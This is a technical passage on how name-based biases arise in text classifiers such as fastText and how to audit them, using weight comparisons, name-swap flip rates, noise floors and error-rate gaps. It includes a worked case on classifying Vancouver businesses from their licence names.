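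A systematic link between a label and a group continues to skew the labels attached to a name as the name becomes more common, whereas chance skew fades. Gardner and colleagues derive why from a task with two equally common labels, in which a data collector discards a fraction r of the examples that combine a certain word with one of the labels, and draws replacements. The share of the word's occurrences that have the other label then becomes 1 / (2 − r). If r is one-half, the share is two-thirds, whether the word occurs a hundred times or a million. More data from the same source only makes the skew easier to detect. More annotators help if their biases are unrelated, but they don't remove biases that a whole society shares.

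For business names, the link between a name and a label may also reflect a real pattern among the town's shops. Suppose that 20% of the shops with a woman's name are craft shops, compared with 5% of those with a man's name. If 1,000 women's names and 1,000 men's names each appear on two shops, about 40 of the women's names will appear only on craft shops, but only two or three of the men's. A fourfold difference in the share of craft shops therefore becomes a sixteenfold difference in the number of names that look like perfect evidence for the craft label.

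Most individual names still don't show this pattern. About 640 of the 1,000 women's names never occur with a craft shop, and training will tend to push those away from "Homecraft", so the weights follow the pattern only on average. The women's names have 2,000 occurrences in total, and their craft-shop share of 20%, against 12.5% overall, gives a z of about 10, although almost none of the names would pass the test alone. Common names show the pattern individually. In 100 occurrences, a woman's name will typically appear with a craft shop 16 to 24 times, and a man's name three to seven times.

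Weights that follow a group pattern look just like arbitrary ones in the classifier's tables. Removing names that appear only once would remove many arbitrary weights but not the weights on common women's names.

Whether such correlations are errors depends on the task. Gardner and colleagues argue that in complex language-understanding tasks every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, since even "amazing" can appear in a bad review. This standard is too strict for business names, where "gems" is good evidence. It is more reasonable for the owner's name, if two shops that sell the same goods should get the same label.

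Models that take context into account also learn correlations between single words and labels. Gardner and colleagues tested a neural network trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with three possible labels, by giving it one word at a time. For each label, the 50 words with the highest z raised the label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 words with the lowest z. A second network, trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, showed a difference of only two points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so these figures may not apply to whole sentences.

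### How pieces of names carry a pattern to new people

Character pieces, which are off by default, can extend a group pattern to a woman whose name was not in the training data. During training, each piece gets the same update as the other features of its text, so `la>` is updated whenever a text contains the name Pamela, Gabriela or Daniela. Updates that reflect the occupations of particular women tend to cancel out, while those that reflect what the women have in common accumulate. As a result, `la>` already has a learned weight when the classifier first processes the name Ludmila.

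Hu and colleagues saw the effect of this averaging when they trained a model to predict gender from the spelling of first names. A model trained only on names with at least 100 users classified 83.3% of US baby names correctly. Including every name, even those with a single user, raised this to 89.7%. They had expected rare names to be poor training data, because one user's stated gender is an unreliable label for a name.

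How far a weight can spread in this way depends on how much the spelling of a name reveals about the person. In US birth records, 34.7% of women have a first name that ends in "a", compared with 1% of men. Longer pieces such as `ua>` capture exceptions to this pattern. People whose first names end in "ua" are 98.1% male because of names like Joshua.

Hu and colleagues' main model is a logistic regression on pieces of names one to seven characters long, with markers at the edges of words. Like fastText, it adds up a weight for each piece, but it also scales the pieces by how informative they are and penalises large weights. No name in the test set was in the training set. The model classified 80.0% of distinct names and 87.6% of users correctly. Accuracy stopped improving when pieces reached about six characters, the longest that fastText's word-vector mode uses by default.

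In *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (2022), Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues ran a similar test on full names from Indian school examinations, electoral rolls and an engineering entrance exam, again keeping test names out of the training data. They predicted caste as well as gender, dividing caste into "General" and the "Reserved" groups for which the government sets aside places. For each study, the table shows the share of distinct names classified correctly by logistic regression on character pieces and by the best neural network.

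| Study | Attribute | Names | Pieces, logistic regression | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gender | Yahoo users | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Vahini and colleagues | Gender | School examinations | 91.0% | 97.1% |
| Vahini and colleagues | Gender | Engineering exam | 87.4% | 96.1% |
| Vahini and colleagues | Gender | Electoral rolls | 73.6% | 92.6% |
| Vahini and colleagues | Caste, two groups | Engineering exam | 68.7% | 73.1% |

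The electoral rolls show that a name can contain information that is lost when a model simply adds up its pieces. The order of Indian full names varies between states, and a woman's name may include her father's, so the same piece can indicate different genders depending on its position. The caste result is weaker than it looks because the larger of the two groups made up about 55% of the exam candidates, and a model could reach 55% accuracy by always guessing that group.

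Religion can be easier to infer from a name, at least for some groups. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, used the names and self-reported religion of more than 115,000 rural Indian households. A linear classifier on character pieces identified 93% of Muslims from a single name, but only 64% of Christians and 42% of Jains. It labeled most of the Christians and Jains it missed as Hindu. Muslim names in South Asia come mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and contain the letters F, Q and Z relatively often. Jain and Hindu names share linguistic roots, and Christian converts often keep their original names.

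Those figures may be somewhat high, since Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi kept duplicate names and some test names were probably in the training data. The same classifier found 81% of the Muslims among 20,000 household heads from Uttar Pradesh, whose religion the researchers judged by hand from their names. The study also shows that pieces let a classifier label more names than matching whole names does. The models with pieces gave an answer for all of the survey's test names, while an older program that looks names up in a reference list could classify only 58%.

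Names are also uneven evidence of ethnicity. *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar* (Hafner, Peifer and Hafner, 2023) audited three name classifiers on equal numbers of British company officers from each group. The tools correctly classified 64–80% of the Anglo-American names but only 33–38% of the African ones. One identified 90% of East and South Asian names but only 49% of Scandinavian ones, and another identified 95% of Chinese names. These tools don't simply add up character pieces, and the audit inferred ethnicity from nationality, so a South African with an English name counted as African. But together with the Indian results, the findings suggest that spelling indicates some groups far more clearly than others. A classifier that uses character pieces could classify a new Chinese or Muslim name much more reliably than a new Jain one.

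The patterns also depend on the population. When Hu and colleagues trained their model on US birth records and tested it on Yahoo's international users, accuracy per person fell from 87.6% to 79.1%.

All of these models were trained to predict gender, caste, religion or ethnicity. They show what information character pieces can contain, but not what a particular business classifier uses. Training a business classifier adjusts the vector for `la>` only to reduce the error on business types. If women and men in the training data run bakeries at the same rate, the updates that move this vector towards and away from "Bakery" will largely cancel out, however well those letters predict gender.

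## How to measure a classifier's reliance on names

To find out whether a classifier relies on names, an auditor can first compare the weights it gives to names associated with different groups, then swap the names in real texts to see whether the output changes, and finally compare error rates between groups. Comparing weights requires only the model file. Swapping names also requires texts like those the classifier will process, and comparing error rates requires correct labels and the group of the person behind each text.

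### Choosing the names

Both the weights and the swaps require a list of names for each group. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) lists about 136,000 first names from the voter files of six southern US states, where over 90% of voters state their race. It gives the share of each name's bearers in each of five racial and ethnic groups, so an auditor can select, say, names with at least 90% of their bearers in one group. *Demographic aspects of first names* provides a similar list based on mortgage applications, which cover more of the country.

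Names selected automatically need to be checked by hand. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) chose names by comparing their embeddings with those of phrases such as "Arab person". The resulting list of Arab men's names includes Rajesh, which is Indian, and Alain, which is French.

Names associated with different races usually differ in other associations too. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 4,026 US residents what they would expect of people based on their names, using 600 names in total. Respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with white names, and expected people with Hispanic or Black names to have less education and income. A fastText classifier's training data may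 contain the same correlations, so a difference in its output between two lists of names may reflect class or migration as much as race.

An audit can miss a name's effect entirely if the name is written differently from the training text. Rosenman and colleagues' list is in capitals, has no punctuation and leaves out names with accented letters, so it has "JOSE" but not "José". An auditor who used this list unchanged to test a model trained on lower-case text would wrongly conclude that the names have no effect. The names need the same cleaning as the training text, and accented spellings need a separate test.

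Rare names tend to have arbitrary weights or none, so if one group's names are rarer, the comparison mixes the effect of rarity with the effect of group. To match the groups on frequency, the auditor can use `model.get_words(include_freq=True)`, which lists how often each word occurred in training.

A classifier's weight for some names mostly reflects other uses of the word. In a business classifier, the weight of "Wendy's" probably reflects the restaurant chain more than women called Wendy. Törnberg's list includes Said and Sung, which become verbs in lower case, and Gautam and colleagues point out that some people in China use English nouns such as "Cloud" as names. A search of the training text will show which names mainly occur in another sense. An auditor who drops these names should report how many came from each group, because the omissions can skew the comparison.

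### Comparing name weights

The auditor computes each name's weight for every label and subtracts the name's average weight over all labels. For each label, the auditor then compares the two groups' average adjusted weights and the spread within each group.

Suppose women's names have an average weight of +0.3 for "Homecraft" and men's names −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. The averages differ by 0.4, which is only half the standard deviation within each group. If the weights in each group are normally distributed, a randomly chosen woman's name has a higher weight than a randomly chosen man's name only 64% of the time.

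The number of names needed depends on the ratio of these two quantities. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, when the standard deviation is s, each group needs about

n = 16 × (s / d)²

names. That is 64 names per group in this example, and 400 if the difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. Adding more texts doesn't make up for a short list of names, since each name belongs to only one group. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which varied founders' names in business pitches to language models, therefore bases its statistical tests on its 36 names, not on its much larger number of model calls.

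A simple test is to shuffle the group labels among the names several thousand times and count how often the difference between groups is at least as large as the real one. With 66 business types, about three would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance, so the auditor has to correct for the number of business types.

In a model without character pieces, some names have no vector. The auditor should count these separately for each group instead of giving them a weight of zero. The list of weights also leaves out word pairs, such as a name and the trade that follows it, and doesn't show how often a name changes the label.

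### Swapping names in real texts

In a name-swap test, the auditor changes only the name in a text and records any change in the label probabilities and the predicted label. The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes. Swapping a name also changes the word pairs that contain it, so the test measures the name's whole effect.

The texts should come from the classifier's actual work. As the example of Daniel's and Sandy's shops showed, two names lead to different labels only when the other words add up to a total within a certain range. The flip rate therefore depends on how many texts fall in that range, so a rate measured on invented sentences such as "Daniel owns this shop" may differ from the rate on real texts.

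Comparing only the label totals from one run with men's names and one with women's names on all the texts would be simpler, but it misses label changes that cancel out. The table shows invented results for three classifiers, each tested on the same 1,000 shops with one man's name and one woman's name.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jeweller" with both names | 560 | 560 | 610 |
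| "Jeweller" only with the man's name | 60 | 105 | 10 |
| "Jeweller" only with the woman's name | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| "Homecraft" with both names | 330 | 330 | 380 |
| Total "Jeweller", man's name | 620 | 665 | 620 |
| Total "Jeweller", woman's name | 610 | 565 | 610 |
| Flip rate | 11% | 11% | 1% |

Classifiers A and C have the same totals, but the name changes the label for 110 shops in A and only ten in C. Classifiers A and B have the same flip rate, but nearly all of B's flips go against the woman's name. An auditor therefore needs both the flip rate and the direction of the flips.

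McNemar's test uses only the texts whose label changed and checks whether the split between the two directions could be due to chance, as with coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 would occur by chance about 39% of the time, but one as uneven as 10 to 0 only 0.2% of the time. Classifier C's label rarely changes with the name, but when it does, the change favours the man's name. This example uses only one name from each group, so the result applies to those two names and not to men's and women's names in general.

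The same kind of table works for ranked lists. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) counts the candidates who enter or leave a shortlist after an edit. It also reports the average change in scores, which can reveal shifts too small to move anyone across the cutoff.

### Swaps within a group as a noise floor

Replacing "Daniel's" with "Sandy's" might flip 11% of labels, while replacing it with "Michael's", a name from the same group as "Daniel's", might flip 10%. Only swaps within one group can show how much of the flip rate comes from differences between individual names.

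Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four models that rank résumés against job advertisements. They used 100 first names for each of four groups and measured how often a résumé dropped out of the top places after they changed the name. On their synthetic résumés, this happened in 31.8% of cases when they changed the gender of the name and 31.7% when they changed its race. Swapping equally common names within one group had very similar effects. Without that comparison, the whole effect would have looked like gender or racial bias.

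A group effect can still exist when the two flip rates are nearly equal. One of the models dropped 63% of résumés from the top five when a woman's name replaced a man's, but 28% when a man's name replaced a woman's.

A short calculation shows why the flip rate is so insensitive to group differences. Suppose that the weights within each group have a standard deviation of s and that the group averages differ by d. The average squared difference between the weights of two names is then

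- 2s² for two names from the same group
- 2s² + d² for names from different groups

If d is half of s, the typical difference grows by only 6%, from 1.41s to 1.50s. The flip rate will barely exceed the noise floor, even though a comparison of average weights would probably detect the difference with 64 names per group. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive a similar rule for language models that make yes-or-no medical decisions. If a patient's group shifts the probability of a decision by 0.1, the expected flip rate rises only 0.01 above the average noise floor of the two groups. They conclude that a flip rate within the floor is not evidence of fairness, and that auditors also need a test of direction. Such a test can miss effects that go in opposite directions in different cases, so an auditor of a business classifier should also check each trade separately.

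Language models can also add noise by giving different answers to the same input. The medical system that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated pairs. A trained fastText model always gives the same output for the same text, but retraining it on several threads can change the weights. An auditor who wants to assess the training method, and not just one model, should therefore train several.

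The noise floor also has to use the same statistic as the main result. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so this comparison would have shown a disparity where none existed. An auditor who reports the range over six groups should compare it with the range over six sets of names from a single group.

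Another check is to test changes that do not involve names. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested a statistic intended to reveal name bias in a search system. The statistic was 1.39 for name swaps but 1.59 for swaps of nonsense words, so a high value did not indicate a problem specific to names.

### What name-swap tests have found

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) ran a name-swap test on real online comments. They took 1,000 comments of at most 50 words from each of four sources: Facebook replies to politicians, Facebook replies to other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures. Choosing comments that contained pronouns,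 rather than names, kept the sample from being tied to one culture's names.

Two neural networks scored the comments, one for toxicity from 0 to 1 and the other for sentiment from −1 to +1. The researchers defined four measures:

- Score sensitivity is the average change in score when a given name replaces the pronoun.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over the comments.
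- Score range is a comment's highest score minus its lowest, averaged over the comments.
- Label distance compares the set of comments labelled toxic before the change with the set labelled toxic after it. It is 1 minus the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged over the names.

| Measure | Facebook, politicians | Facebook, public figures | Reddit | Fitocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
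| Toxicity deviation | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Toxicity range | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Sentiment deviation | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| Sentiment range | 0.360 | 0.420 | 0.376 | 0.364 |

Names changed the sentiment model's scores more than the toxicity model's, partly because the sentiment scale is twice as long. Halving the sentiment ranges gives 0.18 to 0.21, still well above the toxicity model's 0.10 to 0.12. On Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Names tended to matter more in comments with low toxicity scores, where the other words gave little sign of toxicity.

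The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the score at which a comment counted as toxic. Label distance ignores comments that are never labelled toxic, so it differs from a flip rate. If 100 of 1,000 comments were labelled toxic before the change and 100 after it, with 80 in common, the label distance would be 0.33 but the flip rate only 4%. The label distance also includes any effect of replacing a pronoun with a name, whichever name is used.

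These numbers are for neural networks from 2019 and the names of very famous people. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that a famous name can carry meaning that a classifier should use, since comparing someone to Hitler means something different from comparing them to Gandhi. This objection is much weaker for owners' names in a business classifier.

In *Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score?*, Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues (2024) took seven essays by learners of Swedish, each containing a single given name, and replaced that name with each of 80 Swedish, Finnish, Anglo-American and Arabic names. Across the 560 versions, the choice of name made no difference to the language level predicted by either a Swedish BERT model or an older classifier.

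The 560 versions came from only seven essays, which makes the null result less informative. If names could change the level of a third of all essays, a random sample of seven would contain no such essay about 6% of the time. The older classifier did not use names as features, so a name could affect it only indirectly, for example through its length or because it is also a word, like Hope. That classifier also graded only one of the seven essays correctly. The BERT result is better evidence, but the researchers report only predicted levels, not the underlying scores, so they may have missed smaller shifts. One name is also much less likely to change the classification of an essay than that of a two-word business name.

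Larger models should be tested this way too. Törnberg put 200 names into 211 short self-introductions and asked 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. Each comparison paired a white name with an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group, 116 showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

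Most of the average differences were small, but many went in the same direction across models. Eighteen of the 19 models answered "yes" less often for Black names when asked whether the person was self-disciplined, with an average gap of six percentage points. All 19 answered "yes" more often for Arab names when asked whether the person was hireable, by an average of 7.6 points. An audit that asked only about hiring would have missed the unfavourable differences. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems because they probably learned from much of the same text. The significance tests also use pairs of texts, rather than names, as the unit of analysis. Newer models have replaced those in the study, but it shows that large models that use context still need to be tested with name swaps.

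### Comparing error rates between groups

Name-swap tests show what a classifier does when names change, but not whether it works less well for some people. For that, the auditor needs real texts with correct labels. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, use the true positive rate, the share of a group's members with a given true label whom the classifier labels correctly:

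TPR(g, y) = P(predicted label is y | group is g and true label is y)

The true positive rate gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates for the same label. If the classifier correctly labels 60% of jewellery shops owned by women and 80% of those owned by men, the gap for women is −20 percentage points.

Such a gap can make an existing imbalance look larger. If women run 30% of the jewellery shops, at these rates they would run only 24% of the correctly labelled ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the smaller group also has the lower true positive rate.

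A gap of zero corresponds to equality of opportunity, a standard from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The standard depends only on predictions, true labels and groups, not on the features behind the predictions, so a gap isn't proof that owners' names caused it. Women's shops might have vaguer names, such as "Sandy's Treasures", which would be hard to classify even without "Sandy's". To separate the effect of owners' names from that of the other words, the auditor can replace every owner's name with one drawn at random from a common list, repeat this many times and compute the gap again. Any remaining gap comes from the other words.

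The auditor also has to know which group each owner belongs to, and the most reliable way to find out is to ask the owners. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred people's gender from the pronouns in their online biographies, but business registers rarely contain pronouns.

Guessing people's groups from their names can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. If the guesses are wrong for 10% of each of two equally large groups, and the errors are unrelated to the classifier's output, a gap of 20 points will look like 16. But the errors may well be related to the output. For example, the audit would count a man called Sandy as a woman, and the classifier might also treat his shop like a typical woman's shop, which would make the gap look larger.

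Small samples are another problem. When true positive rates are about 70%, the measured gap between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points with 50 shops in each group, and four points with 1,000 in each. For a rare trade, the auditor may be unable to tell a serious gap from no gap.

### What the results mean for fairness

If swapping names within a group often changes the label but the group averages match, the classifier has given arbitrary weights to individual names. It is then unfair to individuals, though comparing group averages would not reveal this. Opposite errors for other women's shops can balance the average, but they don't help the owner whose shop was mislabelled.

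If the weights of one group's names favour a label on average, they make the groups' error rates diverge. Classifier C in the table above would be an example if the same pattern held across many names. It changes few labels, but every change makes a shop with a woman's name less likely to count as a jeweller. The two problems often occur together, since weights can favour one label on average and still vary widely from name to name.

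Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias towards a label. If women's names make the classifier more likely to choose "Homecraft", it will miss more of the women's jewellery shops but recognise more of their craft shops. With 100 shops of each type, 20 more errors on jewellery shops and 20 fewer on craft shops leave the accuracy for women unchanged. An auditor can detect the problem only by computing the true positive rate gap separately for each label.

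## A worked case: predicting a business's type from its name

Most of the name-swap tests described so far involved neural networks. Shapiro ran two such tests on a fastText classifier trained from scratch, so any influence names had on it came from its labelled examples.

### The licence data and the classifier

Businesses in Vancouver need a licence from the city, which publishes their names and types. Shapiro used each business's trade name, or its registered name if it had none, and removed duplicates, a catch-all type called "Office" and every type with fewer than 100 examples. After merging similar types, such as two classes of restaurant, Shapiro had 70,863 names and 66 types. The types differ greatly in size. A broad property category, which includes apartment houses and duplexes, has 12,145 names, while homecraft businesses have 361 and jewellers have 139.

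This cleaning also removed some of the businesses that matter most here, because Shapiro dropped entries whose whole name was in the brackets that mark a person's name in the register. Other businesses with personal names stayed in, such as "Gerald Victor Gionco (Gerald Gionco)". Its licence is for exhibitions, shows or concerts, which nobody could guess from the name. After checking a sample by hand, Shapiro estimated that people would find about 30% of the labels difficult to predict.

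The classifier used 100 numbers to represent each word, a learning rate of 0.2 and six passes through the training data. Over ten training runs, it chose the right type for an average of 60.2% of the 7,087 test names, and the right type was among its top two choices for 73.3%. Always choosing the largest category would be right about 17% of the time.

### Two tests with very different results

Shapiro took given names from lists of popular baby names in Canada and Mexico. For a random-word test, Shapiro generated 10,000 texts per group, each with a given name and a random dictionary word, such as "Daniel's Mirror". For a business-name test, Shapiro put a given name in front of each of the 7,087 real business names, as in "Daniel's Bob's Grocery Store".

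Shapiro then compared how many texts received each label when the names came from one list and when they came from another. The table shows the imbalance between these counts as a percentage of the texts.

| Names compared | Random-word test | Business-name test |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian men's, with the same list | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Canadian women's, with the same list | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| Canadian men's and Canadian women's | 9.85 | 2.04 |
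| Canadian men's and Mexican men's | 18.88 | 2.08 |
| Canadian women's and Mexican women's | 18.78 | 1.68 |
| Canadian men's and Mexican women's | 19.26 | 1.87 |

Shapiro reports averages of 11.35% and 1.54%, but these include the two rows that compare a list with itself. Without those rows, the averages are 16.7% and 1.9%. With random words, the imbalance between different lists is about 25 times as large as the imbalance within a list, but with real business names it is only two and a half times as large.

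The other words in the text probably explain most of this difference. A word like "Mirror" is weak evidence of what licence a business holds, and many dictionary words never occur in the register, so the given name may be the only word the classifier can score. In "Daniel's Bob's Grocery Store", the added name is one of four words, and "Grocery" is strong evidence for a food shop.

Neither test matches how names occur in practice. The random-word test produces names like "Olivia's Mirror", which few owners would choose. The business-name test adds a given name to every business, including companies that would never have one and shops that already do, instead of swapping the names of real owners. A shop called "Sandy's Treasures" is closer to the random-word test, while "Paul Loubert Plumbing & Gas", a real entry in the register, is closer to the business-name test. The low average of 1.9%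 therefore doesn't rule out a much larger effect on small shops whose names combine a given name with a vague word.

### One name can move a tenth of the texts

Each Canadian list has ten names, so each name appears in about 1,000 of the 10,000 random-word texts. If the random words have little effect on the label, nearly all the texts with a given name get the same label, and one name labelled differently from the others shifts the totals by about ten percentage points. The gap of 9.85% between men's and women's names could come from a single name, and the gaps of about 19% from two. Shapiro reports no results for individual names, so this is only an inference from the size of the gaps.

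Comparing a list with itself doesn't rule this out, because both sets of texts use the same ten names in about the same proportions, so the effects of individual names cancel. A proper noise floor would come from comparing two different lists of men's names. Suppose one in five men's names changes the label from "Restaurant" to "Contractor". Two random lists of ten men's names would then contain different numbers of such names 78% of the time, and the average gap between the lists would be about 14 percentage points. That is larger than the gap between men's and women's names in the random-word test. The experiment shows that names can change the label, but not that gender does.

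The gap between Canadian and Mexican names may reflect how rare the names are instead of their origin. Mexican given names are probably rarer in Vancouver's register, so more of them would be unknown to the model. Testing a list of rare Canadian names or comparing two Mexican lists would help to separate the two explanations. The Mexican women's list is also flawed because it seems to split double names. It contains "María" twice and also "José", which on its own is usually a man's name.

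In another respect, the imbalances are too small. They compare totals, so opposite changes cancel out. Shapiro also ignored any type whose totals differed by fewer than five texts. With 66 types, that cutoff alone could leave up to 132 label changes uncounted, since each change lowers one total and raises another. That is 1.9% of the business-name test, as much as the average gap between lists.

Shapiro doesn't report which business types gained or lost from each list of names either. The labels for "Daniel's Gems" and "Sandy's Gems" illustrate the worry, but no result shows that women's names pushed jewellers towards "Homecraft".

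### Replacing names with a placeholder

Shapiro tried two remedies. The first was masking, which replaces each given name with "_", both in training and when the classifier is in use. The second was adding gender-swapped copies to the training data. For example, "Alice and Associates Plumbing Ltd" would be copied as "Bob and Associates Plumbing Ltd", with the same label, "Plumber".

The table gives the results as percentages. The rows for different lists leave out the comparisons of a list with itself.

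| | Original | Names masked | Swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, reported average | 11.35 | 0.01 | 3.32 |
| Random words, different lists | 16.7 | below 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Real business names, reported average | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.90 |
| Real business names, different lists | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Correct labels | 60.2 | 56.6 | 57.9 |

Shapiro first tried to find the names with spaCy, a software library that can recognise names in text, but got better results by matching against a list of given names from the 1990 US census. Shapiro replaced the names with a placeholder because deleting them would have left nothing of a business called "Denny's".

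Most of the fall to 0.01% follows directly from the method, because once "Daniel" and "Olivia" both become "_", the classifier receives the same text and must give the same answer. Surprisingly, the imbalance almost disappeared even though some names on the test lists, including Aria and Ximena, were missing from the census list and so stayed in the texts.

Shapiro concludes that removing most given names from the training data was enough, but doesn't explain why. The original imbalance may have come mainly from names that occurred in the training data. If "Ximena" never occurred there, fastText skipped it, whereas "James" had a weight and could change the label. Masking turns "James" into "_", which occurs with many types of business and so probably isn't strongly associated with any of them. A text with the placeholder would then usually get the same label as a text whose name fastText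 skips. This explanation is an inference and assumes that the model had no character pieces.

Unmasked names still affected predictions in the business-name test. Comparing Canadian men's names with themselves gave an imbalance of exactly 0.00%, as expected if all ten became placeholders. Comparing men's names with women's gave 0.90%, or about 64 texts. If Aria was the only woman's name left unmasked, it appeared in about 709 texts and changed the label of at least 9% of them. In one example from Shapiro, the masked model assigned different types to "Aria Lodge & Associates _ Ltd" and "_ Lodge & Associates _ Ltd". The average may therefore be low more because few names escaped the mask than because those that did had little influence.

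Masking also left many surnames in place, including Ho and Fraser. Surnames can indicate a family's origin at least as clearly as given names do, but both tests used only given names. The results therefore don't show whether a masked classifier treats "_ Ho Contracting" and "_ Fraser Contracting" differently.

### Why masking cost accuracy

Masking names lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which meant about 255 more wrong labels in the test set. Shapiro suggests that some of the original model's performance came from name-based biases. That may be partly true, since a given name can help predict the type of business if women and men in Vancouver tend to run different types.

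But the masking also removed ordinary words. "Lodge & Associates Investigations Ltd" lost "Investigations" because its first two letters match "In", a given name on the census list. If the same rule applied throughout, it would also have removed "Interiors" and "Insurance". Taking "In" off the list made no significant difference to performance, so Shapiro suspects there were many such mistakes. Short names such as Ed and Art could have caused some of them by removing "Education" and "Arts".

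Shapiro's results for four broad groups of businesses also suggest that lost names are not the whole explanation. The table shows the percentage of each group's businesses that the model placed in the correct group.

| Group | Original | Names masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to consumers, such as tailors and massage therapists | 79.2 | 77.3 | −1.9 |
| Sell to consumers and firms, such as contractors | 85.2 | 81.6 | −3.6 |
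| Sell to firms, such as wholesalers and laboratories | 40.6 | 34.7 | −5.9 |
| Public bodies, such as schools and associations | 51.5 | 45.1 | −6.4 |

Laboratories and schools lost more accuracy than tailors and massage therapists, the opposite of what we would expect if the loss had come mainly from owners' given names. Schools are often named after people, which may account for some of their loss, and the public group is small enough that its figures vary by nearly four points between runs. Still, the pattern fits damage to ordinary words better than the loss of information about the owner's gender.

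A more careful mask might therefore lower the score by less than 3.6 points. Shapiro's experiment can't show how much less, because no version of it removes the names and nothing else.

### Why the swapped copies did less

The swapped copies were meant to balance gender, but they affected differences between countries more. In the random-word test, the gap between Canadian men's and Mexican men's names fell from 18.88% to zero, while the gap between Canadian men's and women's names rose slightly, from 9.85% to 10.12%. With real business names, that gap rose from 2.04% to 5.60%.

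All the large gaps that remained involved the Canadian women's list. In the random-word test they were close to 10%, which is the gap that one name out of ten would produce. Aria may be that name. If Shapiro used the same census list to make the copies, the program could neither replace "Aria" nor insert it, so the name would have kept any association it had in the original data. Aria is also a musical term, so it could appear in the name of a business that has no owner called Aria. Confirming this explanation would require results for each name.

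For names on the list, the copies would spread each name over more businesses, which should make its weights depend less on a few owners. That could explain why the gap between the two men's lists disappeared even though the copies had nothing to do with nationality. But copying only the businesses that contain a given name makes those businesses count twice in training, so types with many such names become more common there than in the register. This may be one reason accuracy fell by 2.3 points even though the method deletes nothing.

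### "Bob's Plumbing" and "Bob's plumbing"

With either remedy, the predictions became unstable. Shapiro found that "Bob's Plumbing" was labeled "Plumber" but "Bob's plumbing" was labeled "Restaurant", and considered this sensitivity to small changes a major cause of the differences between the name lists.

FastText treats "Plumbing" and "plumbing" as different words. Since most names in a business register have capitals, the lowercase form may never have occurred in the training data. FastText would then have skipped it and chosen a label from "Bob's", or from the placeholder that replaced it. With so little evidence, the name or placeholder could easily have led it to choose a large category such as restaurants, of which the register has 5,253.

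Judging by this mistake, the model probably used whole words only, which is the default for classifiers, though Shapiro doesn't report this setting. If the model had also used character pieces of three to six letters, "Plumbing" and "plumbing" would have shared 18 of their 26 pieces, enough to keep much of the evidence for "Plumber". The paper gives a window size of 5, but that setting affects only fastText's word-vector mode.

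Statistics offices deal with this problem before training. Insee, France's statistics office, converts descriptions of business activities to lower case and removes punctuation before fastText classifies them, according to its *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026). *The Imitation Game* (Oyarzun, 2018) describes a Statistics Canada system that converts text to capitals and removes accents. Either method would have made the names of Shapiro's two plumbing firms identical.

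### Other attempts to classify firms by name

Later work confirms that a business's name helps predict its trade, though the accuracy depends heavily on the sample and the categories. In *A text mining and machine learning platform to classify businesses*, Bhattacharjee, Etudo and Smith (2021) used 79,500 single-location US firms and about 450 detailed industry codes. A combination of four classifiers chose the right code from the name alone for 70.2% of firms. Adding the firm's homepage, customer reviews and Google's category tags raised this to only 74.6%.

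The extra text could also make an owner's name less influential. Accuracy figures would not measure that benefit, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test the effect of personal names.

An earlier project by some of the same researchers used more text but was less accurate. Cuffe, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Using Public Data to Generate Industrial Classification Codes*, combined names, websites and reviews, but condensed each business name to 20 numbers before classifying it. Their model found the right broad sector for about 59% of firms, including 83% of hotels and restaurants but fewer than 5% of manufacturers. They found that it did best in sectors with distinctive vocabulary, and a manufacturer's website often uses the same words as a shop's.

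Oyarzun reports a higher accuracy, 83% from business names alone, but with a more selective method that looks for words that usually go with one industry code. "Church", for example, appears in the names of about 15,000 businesses, 84% of which are religious organisations. The method could assign a code to only 39,555 of roughly 500,000 Canadian businesses that lacked one, so the 83% probably applies to firms with unusually informative names. The method could also pick out a person's first name if most of the businesses using it were in one industry, but Oyarzun does not examine that possibility.

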